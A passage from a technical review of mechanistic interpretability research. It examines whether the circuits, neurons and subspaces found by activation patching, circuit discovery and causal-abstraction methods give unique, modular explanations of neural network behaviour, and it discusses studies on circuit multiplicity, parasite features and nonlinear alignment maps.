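An interpretation assigns a logical operation to each unit, and the same network can have many interpretations. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If we count any activation above 0.3 as "true", the unit computes "or". If we set the cut-off at 0.7, it computes "and". We could also count low activations as "true", which gives the negations of both operations. The unit therefore has four readings, and each further unit multiplies the number of possible interpretations, as long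 as the units' readings are consistent with one another.

The second route starts with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network where it might be running. A network could compute exclusive-or by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either. These algorithms give the same answers but have different intermediate steps. A placement assigns each intermediate step to some of the network's activations. Researchers test a placement with activation patching, checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In the exclusive-or network, two candidate algorithms had 159 perfect placements, so passing the test didn't show which algorithm the network was running or where.

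The number of explanations rose sharply with the size of the network. It fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic functions at once, which suggests that some of the excess comes from having more units than the task needs. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on similar networks, supports this with its finding that widening the hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Simpler tasks also led to more redundant circuits. Training methods that encourage a network to use few connections were only weakly associated with a unique circuit. Méloux and colleagues also found more than one explanation for an image classifier trained on handwritten digits, so the problem isn't confined to networks trained on logic functions.

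Counts of circuits can exaggerate the disagreement. Adding a harmless edge to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, but not a rival theory. The multiple interpretations are harder to dismiss, because a unit that computes "and" has a different role from one that computes "or".

Méloux and colleagues also asked whether an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, it doesn't, as long as it lets us predict and control what the network does. If understanding does require uniqueness, the field needs stricter criteria than it now uses.

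The pragmatic view is reasonable for many purposes, but prediction and control are demanding standards. Anyone who wants to remove a dangerous skill, for example, needs to know whether another circuit will still produce it after they delete one. For questions about modularity, then, we can accept many explanations of the same behaviour only if they agree about the effects of deletion.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

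A language model has too many subgraphs to test them all, so Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 MLP neurons at a time and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. The study started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, whose researchers asked Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King*. The model correctly answered "Scar", but when they removed a group of 18 neurons, it answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz wanted to know how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary and whether other neurons could do the same job.

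The first experiment used a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, and ten questions about capital cities with two possible answers each. Yavuz measured the margin, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. Zeroing the 12 selected neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The effect carried over to rephrased questions and to ten new questions, where the margin fell by 24%. By the usual standards, the selected neurons appear to store knowledge about capitals.

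Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. If the neurons had been supplying "Paris", values from a question about Stockholm should have reduced the margin. Their activations were almost the same for every question. A typical activation had a size of 2.53 and differed from its average on the other questions by only 0.12. The model depends on this nearly constant signal, but the experiment gives no evidence that the signal contains information about any particular capital. Comparing the group with random neurons couldn't have revealed this, because random neurons don't supply the constant signal either.

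The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied the activations of 12 neurons into its run on the full question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, on 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

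Few questions needed all 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma, and for some other questions a single neuron was enough. Often, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened for 3 of the 10 questions whose answers the 12 neurons together could change in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

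These models may not have two separate mechanisms for the same step, because simply adding up the effects of individual neurons could produce the same result. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1 when patched. If the margin is 3, any four neurons will change the answer, so the 12 can be split into three disjoint subsets that each change the answer on their own. If the model is more confident and the margin is 7, it takes eight of the same neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four.

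Yavuz's results mostly fit this picture. The summed effects of the individual neurons, scaled down somewhat, predicted the effects of the subsets well. Of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, 13 had disjoint subsets that worked, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. The exact size of this difference is somewhat uncertain because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, and the two groups drew on different models and questions.

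These neurons were also much more specific to their questions than the ones in the capitals experiment. Patching them lowered the margin by 152% to 189% on their own question, depending on the model (more than 100% means the answer changed). On other two-step questions, it typically lowered the margin by 9% to 18%. Part of the effect is plain disruption, though, because patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin by 85% to 92%. Since Yavuz chose the 12 neurons mostly for their individual effects, the experiment could also have missed neurons that matter only in combination.

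### Different circuits, same computation?

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five models, using new sequences every time, which gave 75 circuits for the same copying task.

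At first sight, the models seem to use different circuits to copy rare and common words. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from the same frequency band had an average overlap of 38.5% (edges in both circuits as a share of edges in either), compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The difference is small but statistically reliable. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also consistently bigger than those for common words.

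The researchers then took the edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions and added those it had selected for only one band. If the added edges were specialised for rare words, they should have helped mainly with those words. In Pythia-1.4b, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73.3 points on the other conditions. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the edges came from. In the models with more than 70 million weights, the edges selected in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the edges common to all five had lacked.

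Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation, and they confirmed it by swapping activations. At the point of prediction, they replaced the activations for a sequence of common words with those for a sequence of rare words. Every model except the smallest then predicted, in at least 94% of cases, the word that should follow the rare words.

These tests might have been unable to detect real specialisation, so the researchers built a case where they knew it was present. They trained ten small transformers on two rules, and the first token of each prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not recall from the table, while ablating MLPs did the reverse. In these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%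 on average, and circuits for different rules by 21%. This time, the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

Mahale (2026) reached a much less reassuring conclusion in *Explanation Multiplicity*. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent auditors would file the same account. Mahale ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small for the task with Mary and John, using 15,840 combinations of settings that published work had already used. These settings included the ablation method, the measure of success and the choice of prompts. Fewer than half of the combinations, 7,561, produced a circuit.

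Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement saying whether the work happened mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether a small or large part of the model took part. Two statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common one (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to early layers and a large part of the model, and the next most common (28.5%) to late layers and a small part. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, their statements still disagreed about the layers 27.1% of the time. Using a single measure of success reduced the original disagreement more than fixing any other setting did, but only to 59.4%.

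The circuits had a median overlap of 4%. Mahale rejected the possibility that they were interchangeable versions of one mechanism, like those Bayat Makou and colleagues had found, because they didn't get the same examples right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, almost exactly what chance would produce. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

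### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from differences in the circuits' accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and chose a pruning threshold that gave accurate circuits. In all but the smallest model, each circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale's circuits ranged from 51% to 95% accuracy depending on size, and about a third of them had only 10 of GPT-2's 32,491 edges. Guessing between two names would give about 50%, and circuits near that level will differ from each other whatever mechanism the model uses.

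That can't be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for Mahale's largest and most accurate circuits. But kappa is a strict test for accurate circuits, since it mainly measures whether they fail on the same examples. Two circuits could both preserve the real mechanism but fail on different examples because they lost different supporting edges.

The copying circuits may not fail on the same examples either. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, and the circuits' average accuracy ranged from 88% to 96%. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time will agree on 79% of examples even if their errors are unrelated (0.88² + 0.12²), and at 96% they will agree on 92%. The agreement that Bayat Makou and colleagues report is therefore close to what unrelated errors would produce. Their stronger evidence that the circuits are the same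 is that edges found in one condition help in the others and that the activations are interchangeable. Mahale didn't run these tests, so the two studies used different standards for calling circuits the same.

They also varied different things. New examples of the same task don't change what is being tested, but a new ablation method can. A search that sets neurons to zero would include Yavuz's capital neurons, because the model needs their constant signal. A search that replaces their values with those from other questions would leave them out, because they carry no information about the particular question. Both results would be correct. Some of Mahale's disagreement is probably of this kind. That is still a problem for an auditor who has to write one report, but it means we can't read the 73.2% as the rate at which researchers are wrong about the model.

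Mahale's circuits weren't arbitrary, either. Among circuits of the same size, the statements disagreed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for randomly chosen edges. The study covers only one model and one task, and a planned replication on a Pythia model had not yet been run.

### What a second circuit can mean

When researchers find two circuits for one behaviour, the network may contain two complete mechanisms. It may instead have one mechanism spread over many parts, with enough redundancy that some of the parts can produce the behaviour without the rest. Or the test may be so weak that a circuit can pass it without containing the mechanism.

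Accuracy often can't distinguish two complete copies from two partial contributions. Suppose a model answers correctly when a score is above 2. In one network, two parts each supply a score of 6 and the network uses the larger. In another, two parts each supply 3 and the network adds them. Both networks score 6, so both answer correctly.

| Parts left working | Two complete copies | Two contributions |
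|---|---|---|
| a and b | 6 (right) | 6 (right) |
| a only | 6 (right) | 3 (right) |
| b only | 6 (right) | 3 (right) |
| Neither | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |

The answers are the same in every row, so a researcher who recorded only accuracy would find two sufficient circuits in both networks and would need the scores to tell the networks apart. Yavuz's results on two-step questions look more like the second network, because the effects built up gradually as more neurons were patched. In a real model, the Hydra effect can make this difference harder to detect.

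If a model contained a complete copy of a circuit elsewhere, it should still work after the circuit is removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that corrupting a circuit's edges reduced copying accuracy to zero for 69 of their 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six. This counts against a complete spare copy, though the corrupted activations might also have interfered with one. The researchers say their results support the conclusion that the search is unstable and that several subgraphs are adequate, but don't establish that the models contain several independent pathways.

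A weak test can make a spurious circuit look correct. If the right answer in every prompt about Mary and John were the name mentioned first, a circuit that always chose the first name would score 100%, even if the full model worked out who was giving the drink to whom. Reversing the names would expose it. More varied tests can rule out spurious circuits like this one, but not a real second copy of a circuit.

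Only some of these possibilities are relevant to modularity. A skill can still be modular if the network has two complete copies of it, or if it is spread over many components that do nothing else. We can't learn how the network stores a skill from a spurious circuit.

### Coarse circuits and fine ones

A circuit could be the only one for its task and still not be a module, because the same components might also serve every other task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this on six tasks, including addition, logic problems and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, and defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of them. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the components, and once with individual MLP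 neurons.

They wanted circuits to be consistent, meaning that different examples of a task use the same parts. They also wanted circuits to be specific, meaning that ablating a task's own circuit harms performance on that task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does. The table gives results for EAP-IG and for relevance patching (RelP), another way of estimating which parts matter.

| | Heads and MLPs | Individual neurons |
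|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| The same, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The coarse circuits were consistent but barely specific to individual tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks had 17 components in common, 14 of them MLPs. We would expect this overlap if every task needs most of the same large components. It doesn't show that the tasks share any knowledge, since a single MLP contains thousands of neurons and different tasks could use different ones.

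Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani ablated the components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. For the remaining tasks, ablating the components exclusive to one task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as it harmed that task, or more.

The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, which fits the finding by Han and colleagues that different kinds of reasoning depend on different neurons. But the neurons common to most examples made up only about 4% of any one example's circuit. Some of the rest may be noise from the estimates, and some may reflect real differences between examples, since two science questions can require entirely different facts. A test of consistency within a task assumes that its examples rely on the same knowledge, which may not be true of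 a set of exam questions.

Li and Subramani also tried circuits made of sparse features in Gemma 2 2B. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a large learned set. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

The choice between EAP-IG and RelP affected which circuit was found more than the choice of task did. When the parts were heads and MLPs, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 23%, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Anyone who compared an EAP-IG circuit for addition with a RelP circuit for logic could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks.

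### Circuits that come with a guarantee

One response to this instability is to keep only the parts that turn up repeatedly. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches with new examples and keeping the edges that most of the searches find. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to provide a mathematical guarantee.

Their method starts with a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles. It makes 1,000 random versions of the set by deleting each example with a fixed probability, then runs an existing circuit-discovery method on every version. In the standard setting for images, it includes a component if the results give enough confidence that the component would appear in more than 95% of such circuits, and excludes it if they give equal confidence of the opposite. Otherwise it abstains, and the component stays out of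 the final circuit.

The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, adding, removing or replacing up to r examples would not change the decision to include or exclude a component. If p is the probability of deleting an example and τ is the required share of votes, r is log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down. For images, p was 0.6 and τ was 0.95, so r is log 0.55 / log 0.6, or about 1.17, which rounds down to a change to one photograph. Larger sets of examples allow stronger guarantees, and in some tests the guarantee covered 59 changes.

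The certified circuits were also smaller. For the task with Mary and John, the best certified circuit in GPT-2 small used 12.9% of the edges and the best ordinary circuit used 30%, and both got every answer right. For a network that classifies photographs, the best certified circuits used 34% of the components and were 95% accurate, compared with 70% and 83% for the ordinary circuits.

That second comparison is less impressive because the full network's accuracy was only 78%. On a collection of especially difficult photographs, the full network scored 7% and the certified circuits 94%. Each circuit was tested only on photographs of its own class, so a circuit that called everything a crocodile would have scored 100% on crocodiles. A circuit that succeeds where the network fails doesn't reproduce what the network does. It may have isolated the network's knowledge of crocodiles, or it may have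 become biased towards that answer.

The guarantee also covers only changes to the examples. It doesn't cover changes to the discovery method, the kind of ablation or the measure of success, which caused much of the disagreement in Mahale's study. Certification is valuable because it makes a circuit reproducible, but it doesn't show that the circuit is the only one that explains the behaviour. In the example with edges a and b, a method that always tested a first would always return b and never find that a works too.

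### Asking researchers to state their assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers report such results by a standard borrowed from economics, where researchers who claim to have found a cause are expected to state the assumptions under which their data would reveal one. Interpretability researchers would state whether their claim is causal, name their strategy for identifying the cause, list their assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that researchers can use causal inference to work out which conclusions their evidence supports and what further data or assumptions they would need.

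Lin and Liu list three assumptions for activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, patching doesn't activate a parallel circuit that is normally dormant, and the measure of behaviour reflects the property researchers care about. They argue that high scores for faithfulness or sufficiency don't establish any of these.

One paper examined ten well-known interpretability papers to see how often they stated such assumptions. None had a section on its identifying assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separating the measure from the assumptions behind the claim, and three more did so to some extent. Two people then independently assessed 30 papers and found no section on identifying assumptions in any of them.

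The larger audit is weak evidence because the assessors read only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract would rarely mention a section on assumptions even if the paper had one. The two assessors also agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they chose the first ten papers deliberately and that the sample can't show how common the problem is. But their argument doesn't depend on the numbers, since a causal claim needs these assumptions whether or not papers state them.

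Yavuz's experiment with capital cities illustrates the proposal. A paper might claim that 12 neurons hold a model's knowledge of capitals because zeroing them lowers the margin by 27%. The claim assumes that zeroing a neuron removes only information about the question. The researcher could test this by substituting values from other questions, as Yavuz did, and would find the assumption false. The paper could still claim that the model needs these neurons to answer, but not that they hold its knowledge of capitals.

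## Matching a network to an algorithm through subspaces

A circuit search finds parts of a network, and researchers then work out what those parts compute. Causal abstraction starts with a proposed algorithm for the task, and researchers test whether something inside the network behaves like each of its intermediate steps. (Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect placements of two algorithms in one exclusive-or network this way.) If each step has its own part of the network, the knowledge behind the steps is modular. Researchers usually let a part be a direction in activation space instead of a set of neurons. This lets them find modules like those in the rotated network, but it also gives the search more ways to find a spurious match.

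### Swapping one variable at a time

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For circle, circle, star, moon, the answer is no, because only the first pair matches. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, which record whether each pair matches, and outputs yes if they have the same value.

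Suppose a network has two hidden units, p and q. Unit p is 1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, unit q does the same for the second pair, and the network answers yes only if both have the same sign. We run it on a base input (circle, circle, star, moon), which sets p to 1 and q to −1, and on a source input (circle, square, star, star), which sets p to −1 and q to 1. The network answers no both times. We then repeat the base run but copy p from the source run. Both units are now −1, and the answer changes to yes. The algorithm's answer changes in the same way when its first variable takes the source's value, because then neither pair matches.

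Such a swap is called an interchange intervention. It is activation patching in which an algorithm predicts the result. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The example is a good test because both original answers were "no", so the network couldn't pass by repeating one of them.

If we rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example, unit 1 holds (p − q)/√2 and unit 2 holds (p + q)/√2. The next layer undoes the rotation. The table shows the result of the same swap and the accuracy over all 16 combinations of base and source values.

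| Copied from the source run | p and q as the next layer recovers them | Answer | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, −1) | no | 50% |
| Unit 1 | (−1, 1) | no | 50% |
| Unit 2 | (1, −1) | no | 50% |
| Direction that carries p | (−1, −1) | yes | 100% |

Copying either unit is no better than copying nothing, but copying the right direction always works. The alignment map specifies which directions represent which variable. It is an invertible function φ that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, with some coordinates assigned to each variable. To swap a variable, researchers apply φ to the base and source activations, replace the base's coordinates for that variable with the source's, and apply φ⁻¹ to the result to return to ordinary activations.

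The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, under a given map, if every intervention on the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable. To locate the variables, researchers also need each one to have its own block of coordinates, with no overlap between blocks. This requirement makes the method relevant to modularity.

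### Learning the rotation

Nobody knows the right rotation of a trained network in advance, so Atticus Geiger and others developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns it. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of directions each variable may occupy. DAS starts with an arbitrary rotation, swaps the chosen coordinates between many pairs of inputs, and measures how much probability the network gives to the answer the algorithm predicts. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to raise that probability. Finally, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

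The developers of DAS tried this on a network trained to compare two pairs of objects. They couldn't match the algorithm to sets of neurons, but they could after rotating a hidden layer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from the same experiment on a network with 16 units per layer. Rotations matched the two-variable algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, perhaps because the network had largely combined its two comparisons by then.

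DAS is more informative than fitting a probe, because it succeeds only if the network's behaviour changes in the right way. But DAS trains the rotation to pass the same test that researchers use as evidence. Testing on new pairs of inputs can show that the rotation works beyond the pairs it was trained on, but it can't show that the network itself uses the directions DAS found.

### Can a swap work through an unused direction?

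Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that it can, and called the result an interpretability illusion. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the illusion as a combination of two perpendicular directions. The first differs between inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output but doesn't differ between the inputs.

For example, suppose activation a is −1 for the base input and 1 for the source, and later layers ignore it. Activation b is 0 for both, but raising it to 1 would change the answer. The diagonal direction weights a and b equally. The two inputs differ by 2 in a, so they differ by 1.41 along the diagonal. Swapping the base input's component along the diagonal for the source's adds 1 to both a and b, which moves the base input from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The answer changes, although b was 0 in both original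 runs and later layers ignore a.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that using a direction that later layers ignore isn't always a mistake. (Geiger co-wrote both papers.) Suppose a network stores a variable by raising or lowering two units together, so that their activations are (−1, −1) or (1, 1), but the next layer uses only one of the units. The diagonal is still a good description of where the network stores the variable, even though the other unit has no effect on later layers.

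Both sides seem to be right about their own cases. In cases like Wu's, a swap along the diagonal turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1), which the network produces in ordinary use. In the illusion, the swap produces (0, 1), which the network never produces in ordinary use. Checking whether the swapped activations resemble ordinary ones is therefore useful, but it isn't enough, because the same illusion can occur with two directions that are both active.

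Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that distinguishes two kinds of input with a direction that steers the output, when the network doesn't use the first to set the second. They created one in Pythia-1b by choosing a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman … are"). They found a linear map under which swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the model between singular and plural verbs. The model must represent gender and number for other purposes, and the map connected them.

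No researcher would propose that rule, so their second example is more worrying. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might have a variable that records whether to carry a 1. Other researchers had proposed this algorithm as plausible, but searches using rotations had not found the variable. Sutter and colleagues got the swaps to work by using a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activations and then applies a general linear map to two of the new coordinates. A successful swap of the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 changes the answer from 91 to 81.

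When the researchers deleted the two directions that looked like a carry module, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random directions left it at 99.1%. Other components might have compensated for the loss, as in the Hydra effect. But the researchers could also use the carry information to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which would not be expected of a real carry variable. In a comparison test on subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also steered the verb.

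The extra flexibility matters because rotations can't stretch the space, which limits how much a swap can change an activation. In the example with a and b, where the inputs differ by 2 in a, swapping a rotated subspace can change b by at most 1. A general linear map has no such limit. Suppose b starts at −6 and has to pass 5 to change the answer. We can use a and b − 6a as the new coordinates. The base input has a = −1, so b − 6a = 0. If we change a to 1 and hold b − 6a at 0, b becomes 6.

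Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever there are two such directions and each kind of input clusters tightly enough along the first, relative to the inputs' distance from the steering thresholds. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, so restricting the search to rotations reduces the risk of parasite features but doesn't remove it.

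### If any map is allowed

We could also allow nonlinear maps, since the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require an alignment map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that without such a restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it.

The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, which is true of text. Every layer must keep enough information to tell any two inputs apart, and every answer must be reachable from some pattern of activations in every layer. The network must have enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer. It must also already solve the task.

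The proof uses the fact that an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Since every input produces different activations, the map can convert them into two labels, one for the value of the algorithm's variable and one that identifies the input. Swapping the variable creates new combinations, such as the value from input 5 with the identity of input 8. No ordinary input produces that combination, so the map can assign it to any unused pattern of activations that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The match is therefore produced by the map and gives no evidence about which algorithm the network uses.

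Sutter and colleagues then tested whether gradient descent could find such maps by training reversible neural networks as alignment maps. On the task with two pairs of objects, these maps matched the network to the two-variable algorithm almost perfectly in every layer, so the difference between layers that rotations had revealed disappeared. The maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

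Sutter and colleagues found more extreme results in language models, using the task with Mary and John and an algorithm whose one variable records the order in which the names appear. Pythia models with 31 and 70 million weights never learn this task, but the nonlinear maps could still align them with the algorithm. The maps reached 100% accuracy on models of every size with random weights. The problem therefore extends beyond what the theorem proves, since the theorem assumes that the network solves the task and these untrained models do not.

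As the 410-million-weight model learned the task, the rotations' accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance, while an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to see this as support for linear maps but said they couldn't formally justify the intuition. But the rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

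Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map makes the swaps work, because such a map would at least let us control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. Their example is a circuit that computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It never computes whether the second pair matches, but we can recover that from the other two values, since the second pair matches exactly when the first comparison agrees with the final answer. With a nonlinear map, this circuit therefore implements the two-variable algorithm.

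Under this map, we could intervene on the first comparison only by rewriting the circuit so that its final answer depended on the second pair alone. Geiger and colleagues expect that explanations that rely on parts the system didn't already have will fail to predict how it handles new inputs. If a child really has a general procedure for comparing pairs, we can predict that the procedure will work for up and down arrows as well as for shapes.

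Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. Their nonlinear map for the Mary and John task had low accuracy on names it hadn't seen in training. Geiger and colleagues also point out that the nonlinear maps were sometimes impossible to learn, but this is a weaker defence than they suggest. In the main experiments on pairs of objects, learning failed only for an algorithm that begins by copying the first object, where accuracy stayed near 50%. The maps for the other two algorithms were easy enough to find.

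A test on new names could expose a lookup table, but it wouldn't necessarily expose a parasite feature. Llama probably represents whether a sum needs a carry for numbers outside the training set too, so an artificial link between that information and the answer could generalise even if the network doesn't actually use that information to produce the answer.

### Narrow maps miss modules, and wide maps can make them

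Allowing only whole neurons or rotations would miss real structure. In Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, the dissociation score rose from 0.00 for neurons to 0.47 after a general linear map. Another of their experiments shows this more clearly. They trained ten tanh networks to report either the direction of motion or the colour of a noisy display, depending on a cue. Reordering or rotating the neurons did not separate the two skills at all, but a general linear map did, as the table shows (guessing would give 50%).

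| Part deleted | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Deleting either subspace mostly destroys one skill and spares the other. The last row shows that both skills also depend on activations outside the two subspaces, so the separation is incomplete.

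Saha and colleagues tested whether their method was manufacturing modules. The learned maps had an average score of 0.26 in these networks. For each learned map, they tried 100 random maps that stretched the activations by the same amounts but in different directions, and these averaged 0.0009. Maps fitted after shuffling the correct answers averaged 0.01. In the networks trained on eleven tasks, they also tried to separate the task of comparing two stimuli from the version with a delay. No linear map they tried scored above 0.052, as we would expect if the network uses the same comparison for both.

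These controls show that a flexible map can't separate just anything. They don't completely rule out something like a parasite feature, because it exploits real information and shuffled answers leave none to exploit. Even a deletion can mislead when a map stretches the activations. In the example with a and b − 6a, deleting the first coordinate while holding the second at 0 moves b from −6 to 0, so it could change the answer even though the network never used a. Saha and colleagues' search put less pressure on the map to create such a combination than DAS does, because it mainly trained each subspace to contain enough information for its task and did not train the map to produce particular answers after an intervention.

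Their results for larger models rest mainly on retrieval rather than ablation. For images, they looked for one subspace that captures content and another that captures style, then found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each. In the vision model Swin-Base, neighbours with the same style were 1.1 times as common in the style subspace as in the content subspace when the search for subspaces could only reorder neurons. The ratio was 7.2 with rotations and 16.1 with general linear maps.

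They did the same for grammar and meaning in language models. When the search could only reorder Pythia-410M's neurons, the meaning subspace could be used to find a sentence's grammatical counterpart 67% as often as the grammar subspace could. This ratio fell to 15% with a rotation and 6% with a linear map, so the subspaces became much more specialised.

Retrieval, like a probe, shows what information a subspace contains but not whether the model relies on it. In the motion and colour networks, a single direction explained 77% of the variation in motion strength, but deleting it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The vision and language results therefore show that information about style or grammar is separable, but they leave open whether the corresponding skills are. Some of the linear maps for images also stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others,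 so the search had a lot of freedom.

The right class of maps may not be linear. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence by using a vector's direction for the symbol and its size for the symbol's position. If the same symbol appears in two positions, both occurrences lie along the same line, so a linear map can't give each position its own direction. At the time, Geiger and colleagues knew of no established example of a pretrained large language model representing a variable nonlinearly. That is some reason to prefer linear maps for language models, though most researchers have looked for linear representations.

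We can't fix this trade-off by choosing the map that scores highest, since a larger class of maps can always score at least as well. It is better to look for evidence that the search didn't optimise. Deletion and swapping catch different mistakes, so it helps to use both. Llama's apparent carry variable passed the swapping test, but deleting it did almost no harm. By contrast, deleting Yavuz's neurons for capital cities did harm, but swapping their values between questions didn't. A subspace that passes both tests, including on new kinds of input, is a much better candidate for a module than one that passes only one.

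### Do two networks share an interpretation?

Matching a network to an algorithm also requires someone to think of the algorithm, which is hard for most of what language models do. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks work in the same way without first determining how either works. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

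To estimate this, they make variants of each network by changing components that don't contribute to the behaviour. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. They measure similarity by how well a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other. The score, called congruity, is 0 if the network's own variant is always more similar, and 1 if each is more similar equally often.

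The method was tested on networks whose algorithms were known. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Six programs did this, four by sorting and two by counting, and 100 networks were made from each. Congruity was high between networks from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so it reflected broad similarities as well as exact matches.

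For the task with Mary and John, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. It would be useful if researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the results to one with 2.8 billion weights. But models in a family also share their training data and most of their design, which could make their activations similar even if they solved the task differently. The method also relies on a circuit search to find the components that don't matter, so it may share the instability of those searches.

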